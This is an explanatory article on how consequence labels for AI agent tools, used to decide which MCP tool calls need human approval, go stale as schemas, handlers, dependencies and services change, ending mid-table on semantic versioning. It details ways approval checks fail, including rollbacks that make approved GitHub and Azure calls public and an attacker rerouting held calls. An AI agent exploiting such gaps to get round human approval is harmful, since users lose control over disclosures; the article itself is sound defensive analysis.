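# Keeping AI agents' tool risk labels accurate as tools and APIs change

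## What a tool's consequence label depends on

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can act as well as write text. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that other software provides for tasks such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or issuing a refund. Some of these actions can't be undone, so many agent systems ask a person for approval before certain calls. To decide which calls need approval, a system can give each tool a *consequence label*, a description of the worst effects a call can have, such as "read-only", "reversible write", "irreversible" or "sends data outside".

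Developers write such labels by hand or infer them from a tool's code, API specification and documentation. The label describes the tool as it was when someone analysed it, but maintainers keep changing their tools. When a change lets the tool do something worse than its label describes, the label is *stale*. An approval system that relies on a stale label can let an agent take an irreversible step without asking anyone.

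### How an agent calls a tool

The common standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, explains its client-server design. A *server* is a program that offers tools and may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on a network. A *client* connects to the server on behalf of the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant, though people often call the whole application the client.

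A tool call takes two exchanges. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a *tool definition* for each tool. Each definition contains a name, a plain-language description, a machine-readable *input schema* that specifies which arguments the tool accepts, and optional hints about the tool's behaviour. The client passes the definitions to the model. To call a tool, the model writes its name and arguments, which the client sends to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server then runs the code behind that name, known as the handler, and returns the result.

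Take an invented example. A company runs an MCP server for its shared files, and one of the tools has this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "share_file",
  "description": "Share a file with a colleague or a team.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string" },
      "audience": { "enum": ["colleague", "team"] },
      "recipient": { "type": "string" }
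    },
    "required": ["path", "audience", "recipient"]
  }
}
```

An analyst reads the code for `share_file` and finds that its handler adds a person or a team to the file's access list at an outside storage provider. A companion tool removes them, and the provider gives access only to employees. The analyst therefore labels `share_file` a "reversible write", meaning that a call changes something, the user can undo the change, and nothing leaves the company.

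### From label to approval

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple approval scheme with three levels. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions, such as web searches, without interruption. For medium-risk actions, the interface shows a notice and gives the user a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. Before an irreversible or costly action, the agent pauses until the user approves, rejects or edits it.

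*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes by what it takes to recover from a successful call. Waghmare and Sufi also built a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act without asking | Viewing staged changes in Git |
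| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the acting account can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Making a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | Resetting Git's staging area |
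| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect, as with disclosure | Never act autonomously | Running a write query on a database |

If everyone in the company counts as an insider, `share_file` belongs in R1.

One tool can deserve different labels for different arguments. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades each call with its arguments, instead of the tool's name, on its own four-level scale. It puts renaming a file in the user's own workspace one level below sharing a file with an external recipient. Waghmare and Sufi start from the tool's broadest effect and let explicit rules lower the class for narrow forms of argument. They warn against careless rules, because a database query that begins with SELECT may still call a function that writes. A tool that the system does not recognise counts as irreversible.

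An MCP tool definition may include the risk hints `readOnlyHint` (the tool does not modify its environment), `destructiveHint` (its changes may be destructive and not merely additive), `idempotentHint` (repeating a call has no further effect) and `openWorldHint` (the tool deals with outside entities). A client might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server's author omits the hints, the defaults are cautious: not read-only, potentially destructive, not idempotent and open-world.

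But the hints are the server's own claims, and a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true for a tool that deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Many tools also have incomplete annotations or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), by Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov, reports that of 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry, 26.0% had no annotations. Only 12.9% had an applicable destructive or non-destructive marking, since the marking has no meaning on a read-only tool.

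Even honest hints can lead to a different decision from a fuller label. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints of 481 tools into their classes, 118 differed from the labels in their registry. For 20 of these tools, the hints waived an approval that the registry label required, and for 41 they required one that the registry label did not. The registry is itself a draft, though. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of its labels with AI assistance, agreed with only 75 and put 67 in a higher class. So a label may be doubtful even before the tool changes.

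Products differ in how much they rely on tool labels. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 41 open-source agent applications and development kits. In their default setups, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call, 7 prompted the user, and one left the decision to a language model. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI used the tool's annotations to decide. It skips the prompt if a tool's hints mark it as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world, so one wrong hint can let a call run without the user's approval. Of the 16 development kits, 12 offer an approval option or a hook that runs before each call, and developers can use labels there to decide which calls need approval.

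### The inputs of a label and the condition for its validity

A consequence label is the output of an analysis whose inputs are everything that determines what happens after a call. An MCP tool has up to five such inputs. The definition determines which calls the model will write and which arguments the server should accept. The handler code turns those arguments into actions. The handler uses dependencies, including direct ones its author chose and indirect ones that those require. Configuration and credentials control which options are on and what the server can access. Often a remote service, such as the storage provider behind `share_file`, carries out the request by its own rules.

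Write *x* for the state of these five inputs, *E(x)* for the set of effects that calls to the tool can have in that state, and *A(L)* for the set of effects that label *L* allows. The label is valid at time *t* if

*E(x<sub>t</sub>) ⊆ A(L)*,

that is, if everything the current tool can do lies within what the label allows. If the label covers only calls with certain arguments, the same condition applies to the effects of those calls.

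A label becomes false only when a change adds effects that the label doesn't allow. If a change removes effects, the label is still true but stricter than it needs to be. A very broad label, such as "irreversible, and sends data outside", will therefore stay true through almost any update, but people will have to approve many harmless calls.

A label can also be wrong from the start. Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts Git commits in R1 because a "soft reset" undoes them. In their tests, the reset restored ordinary commits, but when a merge was pending, it lost the markers that record the merge. The tool had not changed, so the error was in the original analysis. This kind of error needs a different remedy from a stale label, because re-running the same analysis after every update will repeat the mistake.

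An analysis based only on the tool's definition uses just one of the five inputs. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tests a system of this kind, which predicts risk labels from tool descriptions alone. Reviewers agreed with the predictions less after reading the source code, and mean agreement at that stage was 69.8% on a subset of 97 tools. These labels concern exposure to malicious instructions in outside data, so the figure does not apply directly to consequence labels. But agreement fell because descriptions often cover a tool's function and little else, which probably affects consequence labels too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) treats undeclared side effects as a distinct type of mismatch between a tool's description and its code.

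### Five changes to one tool

Suppose the maintainer of `share_file` adds `public` to the permitted audiences. The handler could always create public links, but the server rejected the value while it was missing from the schema. Now a call can put a file on the open web, where strangers may copy it before anyone withdraws the link. This makes the label false, and clients can see this from the new value in the schema. Such a change is a *widening*, a schema change that lets a tool accept something it did not accept before. Other edits to a definition, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the description, leave the label true.

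A new release of the handler can make the label false without any change to the definition. Suppose the original code added a team to the file's access list, and the new code replaces the list with that team. Removing the team would not restore access for the twelve people who had it before, and nobody kept a record of them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found real pairs of releases that behaved differently under the same definition. Two versions of the reference MCP server for Git published the same relevant definition, but the older one treated an argument as a Git option and created a file, while the newer one refused the call. The database server DBHub altered a database in read-only mode in version 0.22.2 and rejected the same call in version 0.22.6. In both pairs the newer release is safer, so the risk comes from a rollback or from an old copy that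 is still running.

A change in a dependency can make the label false even if the handler's own code stays the same. Suppose the handler uses a storage library, which uses an error-reporting package that the server's maintainer has never looked at. An update makes this package attach the whole request to each crash report and send the report to the package's vendor. The label is now false, because file paths and recipients' names leave the company whenever a call crashes. Neither the tool's definition nor the handler's code shows this, so an analyst would have to examine the exact versions of all installed packages to find out.

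A change to configuration or credentials can make a label false, depending on what the change allows. For example, the server's operator might replace an access token for one project folder with a token for the company's entire drive. The tool can now reach far more files, but "reversible write" remains true because the user can still withdraw every share and nothing goes to outsiders. This kind of label describes how bad an effect is, not how many files it can touch. The label becomes false if the new token instead belongs to an administrator whom the provider exempts from its ban on outside recipients. Neither change appears in the tool's definition, because the token is used between the server and the provider. Credentials that the client itself presents are a partial exception, because a server may list different tools for callers with different permissions.

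In the last change, the storage provider redefines a "team" to include guests from other companies. Sharing a file with a team that has guests now discloses it to outsiders, so the label is false. Again, the tool's definition doesn't reflect the change, and neither do the handler, its dependencies or the server's configuration. Even the operator may not know about it, unless the provider announces it and somebody reads the announcement.

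### What a client can learn through the protocol

The new `public` value is the only one of these changes that appears in anything the server publishes, and a client has to fetch the definition again to see it. MCP has two features that help with this, and both apply only to the tool list.

A server that has declared support for list-changed notices should send one when its list of available tools changes, though "should" in a specification is a strong recommendation, not an obligation. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) says the notice goes only to clients that have opened a notification stream and asked for this type of message. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, a server built with the official Python development kit sends each notice once with no replay, so a client whose connection dropped has to subscribe and fetch the list again. The notice gives no details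 of the change, so the client must compare the old and new definitions, for instance with a definition hash, a short fingerprint of the text. A new handler or dependency does not change the list, so it does not call for a notice.

The other aid is an expiry time. Since the specification of 28 July 2026, every answer to `tools/list` must include a field named `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds after receipt for which the client may treat the list as fresh (Model Context Protocol, *Caching*, 2026). With a value of 300,000, a client that fetched the list at noon can use its copy until 12:05. If the server's maintainer publishes the new schema at 12:01 and the client receives no notice, the client works from the old definition for four more minutes. A notice makes the cached copy invalid at once. The specification describes the value as a hint, not a guarantee, and the server may change its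 tools before the time runs out. Clients do not have to cache the list, and the Python kit's default value is zero, so the list expires immediately.

Four minutes make little difference for the `public` value, since a model that has not seen it is unlikely to use it. A call that omits an argument is riskier, because a new release may change the default, as Kim and Kang showed with GitHub's MCP server. "Fresh" here describes only the copy of the tool list. A client can have a fresh definition and a stale label, as happens when the handler, the error-reporting package or the provider changes.

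A Model Context Protocol `tools/call` request has no field that identifies which release of the handler the client expects to run. The official schema defines the request as the tool's name, its arguments and some protocol metadata, plus two optional fields for retrying a call after the server has asked for more input. Tool definitions also have no version field that a client could send back.

The July revision made this gap more likely. Under the previous specification, a server could issue a session identifier that tied the client to one running copy of the server, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate. The new version has no sessions, so any request can go to any copy. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as an advantage because it makes large services simpler to run. Two identical calls a second apart may therefore run different code while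 an operator is replacing an old release with a new one. Servers should state their name and version in each result, but that information arrives after the call has taken effect. The server reports it without verification by the protocol, and the schema advises clients not to rely on it for security decisions.

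## GitHub's MCP server: an omitted argument that changed meaning

GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets agents work with its platform. The server's `create_repository` tool requires a name for the new repository and accepts an optional argument, `private`. Setting `private` to `true` limits access to chosen people, and setting it to `false` makes the repository public.

In June 2026, GitHub changed the default for the `private` argument. When a call omits it, version 1.3.0 of the server creates a public repository, and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. GitHub merged the change on 15 June and published 1.4.0 two days later. The documentation for 1.4.0 includes the new default in its description of the argument (GitHub, 2026).

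Kim and Kang sent the same call to unmodified copies of both releases and recorded the request each copy would have passed to GitHub, so the test created no real repositories.

| Arguments in the call | Result under 1.3.0 | Result under 1.4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Public repository | Private repository |
| Name and `private: true` | Private repository | Private repository |
| Name and `private: false` | Public repository | Public repository |

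The handler reads `private` from the call, fills in a default if the argument is missing, and passes the value to GitHub's API. The two releases use opposite defaults, so they behave differently only when a call omits `private`.

### How one approved call can have two results

Suppose a company runs this server for its staff, and a user asks an agent for a private repository named `project-x`.

1. The client fetches the tool list from a server running 1.4.0 and passes the definitions to the model.
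2. The model reads that repositories are private by default, so it writes a call containing only the name.
3. The client holds the call for approval. A colleague who knows the default sees the name `project-x` and approves.
4. Before the client sends the call, the company's operator finds an unrelated fault in 1.4.0 and goes back to 1.3.0.
5. The call reaches 1.3.0. Its schema also makes `private` optional, so the server accepts the call, and the handler fills in `false`. The repository is public.

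The model followed the definition correctly, and the colleague approved the exact call the client sent. A filter that inspects arguments would find nothing wrong, because the arguments never changed. Kim and Kang call this failure *schema-epoch drift*, in which a call written under one pairing of definition and handler runs under another that gives it a different effect. Ordinary maintenance can cause it, but so could an attacker who controls only the routing of requests, by withdrawing the 1.4.0 copies while an approval is pending.

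An empty public repository discloses little beyond its name and description, but the agent's next call may expose more. GitHub's `push_files` tool takes an owner, a repository, a branch, a message and the files to upload, none of which indicates who can see the repository. If the agent still assumes that `project-x` is private, it may upload confidential code to a public repository. The owner can make the repository private afterwards but can't delete copies that strangers have already made.

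### Rollbacks and mixed copies

The June update made the name-only call safer, so the risk is that an agent will call the old release after a rollback, during a gradual update, or on a user's own machine. Users can run the server locally with Docker, a program that runs packaged software, and GitHub's instructions for doing so don't specify a package version. Docker normally reuses a package it has already downloaded, so a laptop set up before June may still use the old default.

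Kim and Kang reproduced the mixed case with two copies of each release behind HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among servers, configured to choose a copy without looking at the request's content. Whenever a name-only call written from the 1.4.0 definition reached a 1.3.0 copy, that copy requested a public repository. If both releases receive equal traffic, this would happen to about half of such calls. "Sticky" routing, which keeps a client on the same copy, removed the mismatch. Writing `private: true` in the call made the mismatch harmless but did not remove it.

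The rollback was done with Kubernetes, a system that runs several copies of a program and replaces them when the operator changes the version. The client reached the server through ContextForge, an IBM gateway that stores its own catalogue of tool definitions. A model wrote a name-only call from the catalogue's 1.4.0 definition. While the call was on hold, a standard rolling update replaced all four copies of the server with 1.3.0. Every held call then requested a public repository, whereas control calls without a rollback requested a private one. The server's address and the tool's name stayed the same, so the client could not have detected the change from either.

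Such rollbacks matter most where many people share a server, because one operator's decision to go back a version affects all of them at once. Microsoft (2026) promotes shared use of its Azure MCP Server, which a company can run as a central service for its developers and internal agents.

### A call held during an update

A client could protect users by discarding a waiting call when the server announces new definitions. Kim and Kang tested what happens in practice, using the permission handling of OpenAI's Codex and a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They built an artificial tool that sends something to a recipient, which the call may omit. An omitted recipient defaulted to a permitted destination in the tool's first version and to a protected one that the user had not authorised in the second. Both destinations were programs on the test machine that recorded what arrived.

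The model read the first definition and wrote a call with no arguments. While the call waited for permission, the server switched to the second version and sent a list-changed notice. Codex kept the original call. In all 12 held calls, covering four patterns of update, the message went to the protected destination. In six control calls, with no update or a compatible one, it went to the permitted destination. In two more controls with strict checking, the call stopped before it had any effect.

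The controls show that the update caused the different outcome. The runs also show that a notice alone won't necessarily stop a call the model has already written, but twelve runs of a purpose-built tool can't establish how often this happens to real users.

Instructions to the model helped only partly. When Kim and Kang prompted models to write safe values explicitly, the models did, but 9 of 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose schema the model had seen, because a model can't control which release receives its call. In eight other trials, telling the model to reread the schema never made the client fetch the tool list again.

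### A default that an explicit argument cannot restore

For GitHub's server, an explicit `private: true` is a good defence because both releases support it. Setting an argument explicitly does not work when one release lacks the option, as happened with the Azure MCP Server. One of its tools creates a Redis resource, a fast data store for frequently needed information. Version 2.0.0-beta.32 added an option for public network access and turned it off by default. The previous version, beta.31, had no such option and always requested public access. Kim and Kang compared the two versions with 30 pairs of calls that omitted the option. Each time, beta.31 requested a store open to the public internet and beta.32 requested a closed one.

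After a rollback to beta.31, explicitly turning public access off in a call has no effect, because the older handler doesn't read that option. The user would have to change the setting in Azure afterwards. Strangers must still authenticate to get the data, but an open network address removes a layer of protection. In *Introducing the PublicNetworkAccess property to Azure Managed Redis*, an announcement on Microsoft's community site, Wang (2025) describes the underlying setting as a security-related breaking change and recommends turning public access off. Beta.32 changed the tool's default to match that advice.

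The standard risk hints are too coarse to show whether public network access is on or off by default. Microsoft marks the Redis creation tool as destructive, not read-only and not open-world, and these markings fit equally well with either default. A version of Microsoft's reference page for the tool lists five parameters but doesn't mention public network access, so an analyst who inferred a label from that page alone would not know there was a default to check.

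### When the definition stays the same

In the GitHub and Azure cases, the tool definition changed along with the default, so a client that fetched the definition again could at least notice a difference. Clients of the reference Git server and DBHub could not notice the change this way, because the behaviour changed while the relevant definitions stayed the same.

The Git server's `git_diff` tool displays the differences between two versions of a project's code. Version 2025.11.25 could also create a file through this tool, whereas version 2025.12.18 refused the same call in all three paired runs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists every release before 2025.12.18 as affected. The read-only label that would seem natural for this tool was therefore wrong from the beginning, rather than stale, and the update made it correct.

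Bytebase's *DBHub* page presents the database server's read-only mode as a guardrail, so an operator who turned it on could reasonably label the query tool "read-only". That label was false under version 0.22.2, which did not fully enforce the setting. Version 0.22.6 rejected the offending call with an explicit read-only error in all five runs.

There were only a few runs for each server, but every handler gave the same result each time, as one would expect from ordinary program code.

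A call's result can change even when the release stays the same. Kim and Kang demonstrated this with a server for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In a session that had no tasks, a small model running locally wrote a call to the tool that lists tasks and gave no arguments. Before the call ran, the client lost its connection and reconnected to a different session, which contained one task that the researchers had placed there. The call returned that task in all three runs. When the researchers kept the call in its original session, it returned an empty list each time.

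The "read-only" label was still accurate for this call, because the call changed nothing. It would have been wrong if it had also said that the call read only the user's own session. A session change can therefore make a label stale if the label covers whose data a call can reach, as well as what the call does to that data.

### Labels for calls instead of whole tools

Whether GitHub's change made a label stale depends on what the label describes. Under either release, `create_repository` can make a public repository if a call asks for one. A label that describes the tool's worst effect must therefore allow for disclosure both before and after the update, so it stayed accurate. But the update did invalidate an approver's expectation that a call giving only a name would create a private repository.

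However, the whole-tool label marks every call that creates a repository, even an explicitly private one, as a call that may disclose something to outsiders. A company that wants to let agents create private repositories without asking needs a label for each form of the call. The labels for `private: true` and `private: false` stay the same across both releases. Only the label for the name-only call depends on the release, so it should record which release it was established for. Kim and Kang's proposed remedy builds on this by checking each waiting call against the release that would run it.

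A client could avoid some of the difficulty by filling in the default itself before it asks for approval. The colleague would then see `private: true`, and the server would receive the same value. This would protect the GitHub call from a rollback and show the colleague more clearly what they are approving. It would not protect the Azure call, because the older release has no matching option.

### Updates that make a label too strict

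Suppose a company labelled the name-only call under 1.3.0 as "sends data outside" and required approval for it. After the update to 1.4.0, the call creates a private repository, but it still needs a person's approval because the label hasn't changed. Nothing unsafe happens, but people spend time on unnecessary approvals and may start to approve without reading.

In all four pairs of releases from GitHub, Azure, Git and DBHub, the newer version was safer. The Git and DBHub cases come from published security advisories, and the other two from deliberate changes to safer defaults, so the selection favours improvements and doesn't show that updates usually make tools safer. But the cases do count against treating the old release as the safe choice. If a company had kept the old Git server running until somebody reviewed the new one, a supposedly read-only tool could have written files for longer.

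Relaxing a label also needs more care than tightening it, because old and new copies may run at the same time. Let *E<sub>old</sub>(c)* and *E<sub>new</sub>(c)* be the possible effects of a call *c* under the two releases. While either release may receive the call, a valid label *L* has to allow the effects of both:

*E<sub>old</sub>(c) ∪ E<sub>new</sub>(c) ⊆ A(L)*.

The label for the name-only GitHub call must therefore allow for a public repository until the last copy of 1.3.0 stops receiving requests. If the operator later rolls back to 1.3.0, the stricter label must return before the first old copy does, and it must also apply to calls already waiting.

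## How often MCP tools change: a registry census and a version study

Kim and Kang chose the GitHub, Azure, Git and DBHub releases because their behaviour differed, so those cases can't show how common such updates are. Two larger studies from 2026 counted changes. One compared the public listings of thousands of servers, and the other compared the tools of 515 servers from release to release.

### What the official registry records

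The official MCP registry is a public directory where developers list their servers. In August 2026, Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University downloaded the full registry and counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025 (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026).

A version record contains a description of the server, a publication date, and details of how to get or reach the server, but not the software itself. About 73% of the records name a package that users can install, and 36% give a remote endpoint, the web address of a hosted copy.

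None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. If `share_file` were in the registry, its listing could stay the same word for word after its maintainer added `public` to the permitted audiences, or after the handler or its dependencies changed.

Kraishan also scanned source code for security weaknesses and in the process recovered 69,027 tool declarations from 4,238 repositories. These came from a single snapshot of the code, so they can't show how the tools had changed.

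### How the census compared versions

Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version of a server with the next, making 37,160 comparisons in total. Each comparison covered the description, the package identifiers and the remote endpoints.

Kraishan then sorted the differences into types. A change is "additive" if the server offers something new alongside the old, such as a second package. It is "breaking" if the server removes a package or an endpoint. It is "silent semantic" if the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes, such as when a developer rewrites the description or moves the endpoint to another host.

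| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote endpoint added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote endpoint removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

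A server can appear in several rows. The percentages exclude the 12,743 servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry.

The other 4,353 servers with more than one version showed no change. Kraishan compared package identifiers, so a new release of the same package does not count as a change. Many of those servers probably had new code even though their listings stayed the same.

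### What "silent" means in the census

Kraishan identifies silent changes by comparing two public records, so anyone who reads both can see what changed. Normally, a silent change means one that reaches users without notice or new approval. A change in Kraishan's count may not have reached users who installed the older package. The census also doesn't count changes that users can't see, such as when an operator replaces the code at a remote endpoint without publishing a new record.

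Most of the silent changes are rewritten descriptions. Any rewrite counts as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their description at least once. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters. Correcting a spelling mistake adds one server to the count, and so does changing "Search your mailbox" to "Search your mailbox and send email". The second edit might reflect a new tool that needs a label, but the spelling correction doesn't affect any label.

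The 40.6% figure includes harmless wording edits and misses any change to a tool's schema, handler or dependencies that doesn't alter the listing, so it is neither the rate of stale labels nor an upper or lower limit on that rate.

### Servers that moved to another host

The 370 servers whose endpoints moved to another host matter more for labels. Their endpoints moved 441 times in total, while the servers kept their names in the registry. Kraishan considers this the closest visible equivalent of a *rug pull*, a malicious change to a tool after users have approved it. A user who trusts the name may now be sending requests to a machine that somebody else controls, and MCP has no message to announce the move.

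Kraishan expects most of the moves to be routine migrations, for example to a new hosting company, and does not claim that any were malicious. The registry's records can't be used to tell routine moves from malicious ones. The result is not due to a few servers that publish constantly. One server had 1,159 versions, but limiting each server to at most 20 comparisons changed the share of servers that moved by less than 0.05 percentage points.

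Moving a tool to a new host can make its risk label stale because the new host may run a different handler, with different dependencies and credentials, even if it returns the same tool definitions. The new host also receives the arguments of every call, which may include file names or message text. If the operator moved identical software to a machine under the same control, the label is still valid. A change of host is therefore a good reason to analyse the tool again and find out which of these happened.

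After the move, a client that saved the server's address at installation may keep contacting the old host, while a client that looks up the name again will use the new one. Two users could then reach different hosts under the same server name, so a label for a remote tool should record both the host and the server's name.

Names can also disappear from the registry and return. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, recorded 778 such returns over 89 days. In 43 of them, the listing had changed when it came back. Most of the disappearances were probably brief technical faults, and the registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a web domain, which makes it hard for a stranger to take over a name. Bharti's data do not include ownership, so they can't rule out takeovers.

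### How soon servers change

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. Kraishan concludes that a server reviewed at installation has typically already changed the same day.

The median doesn't support a conclusion that strong. It leaves out servers that never changed, and the time is apparently counted from when the developer first lists the server, which may be months before a given user installs it. Developers often notice a mistake in a new listing and fix it within the hour. The mean was 10.3 days, much higher than the median, so some servers first changed long after they were listed.

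Measurements by Bharti, an independent researcher, give a better idea of what an established user can expect. Bharti compared 120 snapshots of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using one hash of each full listing and another of its description. Over a 30-day period, about 11.9% of the listings present at the start changed in some way, and 3.3% changed their description. Of the 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed their listing during the study.

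The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, so projecting from the daily rate overestimates how many servers change over a month. About 1.5% of listings changed on a typical day. If those changes had been spread randomly across servers, 36% of servers would have changed within a month. The true share was a third of that because the same servers kept changing.

Newly listed servers changed most often. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their arrival and found 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week and 6.9 in the tenth. This fits Kraishan's median of zero days. Labels for newly published servers therefore probably need checking most often.

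A company that uses 50 servers typical of the registry can expect about six of their listings to change in a month, including one or two descriptions. This gives a rough idea of the work needed to follow the listings, but the company's tools could change more or less often than the listings do.

Bharti also examined 18,543 stored safety verdicts that a language model had given on server descriptions. For 747 verdicts, or 4%, the registry no longer contained the text that the model had assessed. In 368 of these cases, the developer had changed the text after the verdict. In the other 379, the verdict was out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A system that assigns consequence labels could make the same mistake, so it should check that it is analysing the current version.

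### Silent changes and security weaknesses

Among 6,699 servers with several versions and available source code, Kraishan found that those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of at least one high-severity security finding in their code (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42).

An odds ratio of 2.96 compares odds, so the probability is less than 2.96 times as high. For example, if 8% of servers without silent changes had a finding, about 20% of servers with silent changes would have one.

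The findings come from a program that searches code for suspicious patterns. Most of the high-severity ones concern unauthenticated network exposure, such as a server that accepts connections from any machine without checking who is connecting. Kraishan checked 42 of these by hand and found that 30 were real. For command injection, another high-severity class, only 7 of 42 were real.

Kraishan notes that the result is a correlation and suggests that careless development causes both the weaknesses and the changes. The odds ratio is not adjusted for project size, which could also explain part of the correlation. In a separate analysis, Kraishan found that servers with more code files were more likely to have a high-severity finding, and larger projects may also edit their listings more often. The scan covered the code at one point in time, so it can't show whether a weakness appeared before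 or after a change.

A company could still use silent changes to choose which servers to inspect first. But the accuracy of a server's label doesn't establish whether the server is secure. For example, a server with an accurate label can still have an exposed network port.

### Changes to the tools themselves

Seeing how tool definitions change requires obtaining old releases of a server and comparing their tools. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCPEvol-Bench* for servers on npm, the main public directory of JavaScript packages. They wanted realistic changes for their test of how well agents cope with changing tools, in which most leading models did worse after updates.

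The version study found 1,461 server packages with a version history and kept the 515 that could be deployed. These had 9,273 versions, about 18 per server, and 6,436 distinct tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, leaving 45.4% unchanged.

If an analyst had labelled every tool in each server's first release and never updated the labels, more than a fifth of them would describe tools that no longer exist. About a third would describe tools that have changed, and some of those labels would no longer be accurate. The analyst would also have no labels for tools that developers added later, and the average number of tools per server grew over time.

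Liu and colleagues also found that the same six kinds of change were the most common in both the npm releases and the servers they tracked over time on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers. The table applies each kind to `share_file` and its "reversible write" label.

| Kind of change | Example | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in a tool's description | "Share a file with a colleague or a team" becomes "Give a colleague or a team access to a file" | None by itself |
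| New tool | The server gains `delete_file` | `share_file` keeps its label, but `delete_file` needs one |
| New wording in an argument's description | `path` gets a clearer explanation | None by itself |
| New optional argument | `expires` sets an end date, or `notify` sends the file's name to any email address | `expires` leaves the label true, but `notify` makes it false |
| Tool replaced by a new implementation | A rewritten handler replaces a team's access list instead of adding to it | The label becomes false |
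| New description and new optional argument together | The maintainer adds `notify` and describes it | The label becomes false |

On npm, new descriptions and new tools were the most common changes. On Smithery, developers more often changed arguments, perhaps because hosted services try to keep their set of tools stable for existing users.

New wording can still affect what an agent does. One of Liu and colleagues' simulated updates lengthened the description of a train-ticket search tool's departure-station argument, adding a mention of another tool that looks up station codes. An agent had previously searched all trains between Beijing and Shanghai, but after the update it looked up the codes and searched only one station in each city. The answer was worse, but the tool had gained no new abilities, so a "read-only" label would remain true.

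The 54.6% figure covers each server's whole history on npm, and these histories differ in length, so it can't be converted to a monthly rate. It also may not apply to all MCP servers. The researchers dropped almost two thirds of the packages because they could not deploy them, and many of those were probably abandoned projects. The remaining servers may therefore have changed more than average.

### Remote servers that stopped working

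Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery once a week for three months. The share available fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The most common errors were "bad request" (18.9%) and "internal server error" (16.7%). The researchers attribute these errors to incompatibilities that arose as servers changed, although missing settings or credentials can also cause a "bad request" error.

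A server's old label does no damage while the server is down, because it can't carry out a harmful call. But a user may switch to another server with a tool of the same name, and the old label isn't a reliable guide to the new tool. If the original server comes back, the operator may have changed its code to get it working again, so the label needs another check before agents use the tool.

### The share of changes that alter a consequence

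Kraishan counted edits to listings, and Liu and colleagues counted edits to tools. Neither study compared the worst effects of a call before and after each edit, so their counts don't measure how often a change makes a tool's consequences worse.

The number of labels that become stale depends heavily on the missing number, *h*, which is the share of tool changes that add an effect the label doesn't allow. If *c* is the share of labelled tools that change in a month, and all the labels are valid at the start, the share that becomes stale during the month is *c × h*. A company with 500 labelled tools, 12% of which change in a month, would get a stale label about every seven weeks if *h* is 1%, but 15 a month if *h* is 25%. Broad labels would also have a lower *h* than narrow ones.

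*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), a smaller study of input schemas, examined 604 releases of 39 server packages. Of the 580 changes that kept every old call valid, 412 also widened what the tool accepted. Many widenings do no harm, and the sample can't establish a rate for all servers.

To estimate *h* directly, researchers could randomly sample pairs of consecutive releases and have analysts label each release from its code without knowing which is newer. They would then count the pairs in which the newer release has an effect that the older release's label doesn't allow. They could do this for open-source packages if they also installed the dependencies each release used at the time. It would be much harder for remote servers, because operators often keep the code private and old versions disappear once replaced.

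## How often libraries and web APIs change behaviour between versions

No one has measured *h*, the share of changes that add an effect the label doesn't allow, for the libraries and web services that tools rely on. But researchers were studying these libraries and services long before MCP existed, and they have counted a related event, the *breaking change*. A change is breaking if it makes some existing use of a library or API fail or give a different result. These counts show how often the code behind a tool changes in ways its users could notice, but not how often the tool's consequences get worse.

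### What a version number means

Many package maintainers number their releases by *semantic versioning*, a convention first specified in 2009. They raise the major, minor or patch number to signal what kind of change users should expect.

| New release after 2.4.1 | Part raised | What the maintainer promises |
|---|---|---|
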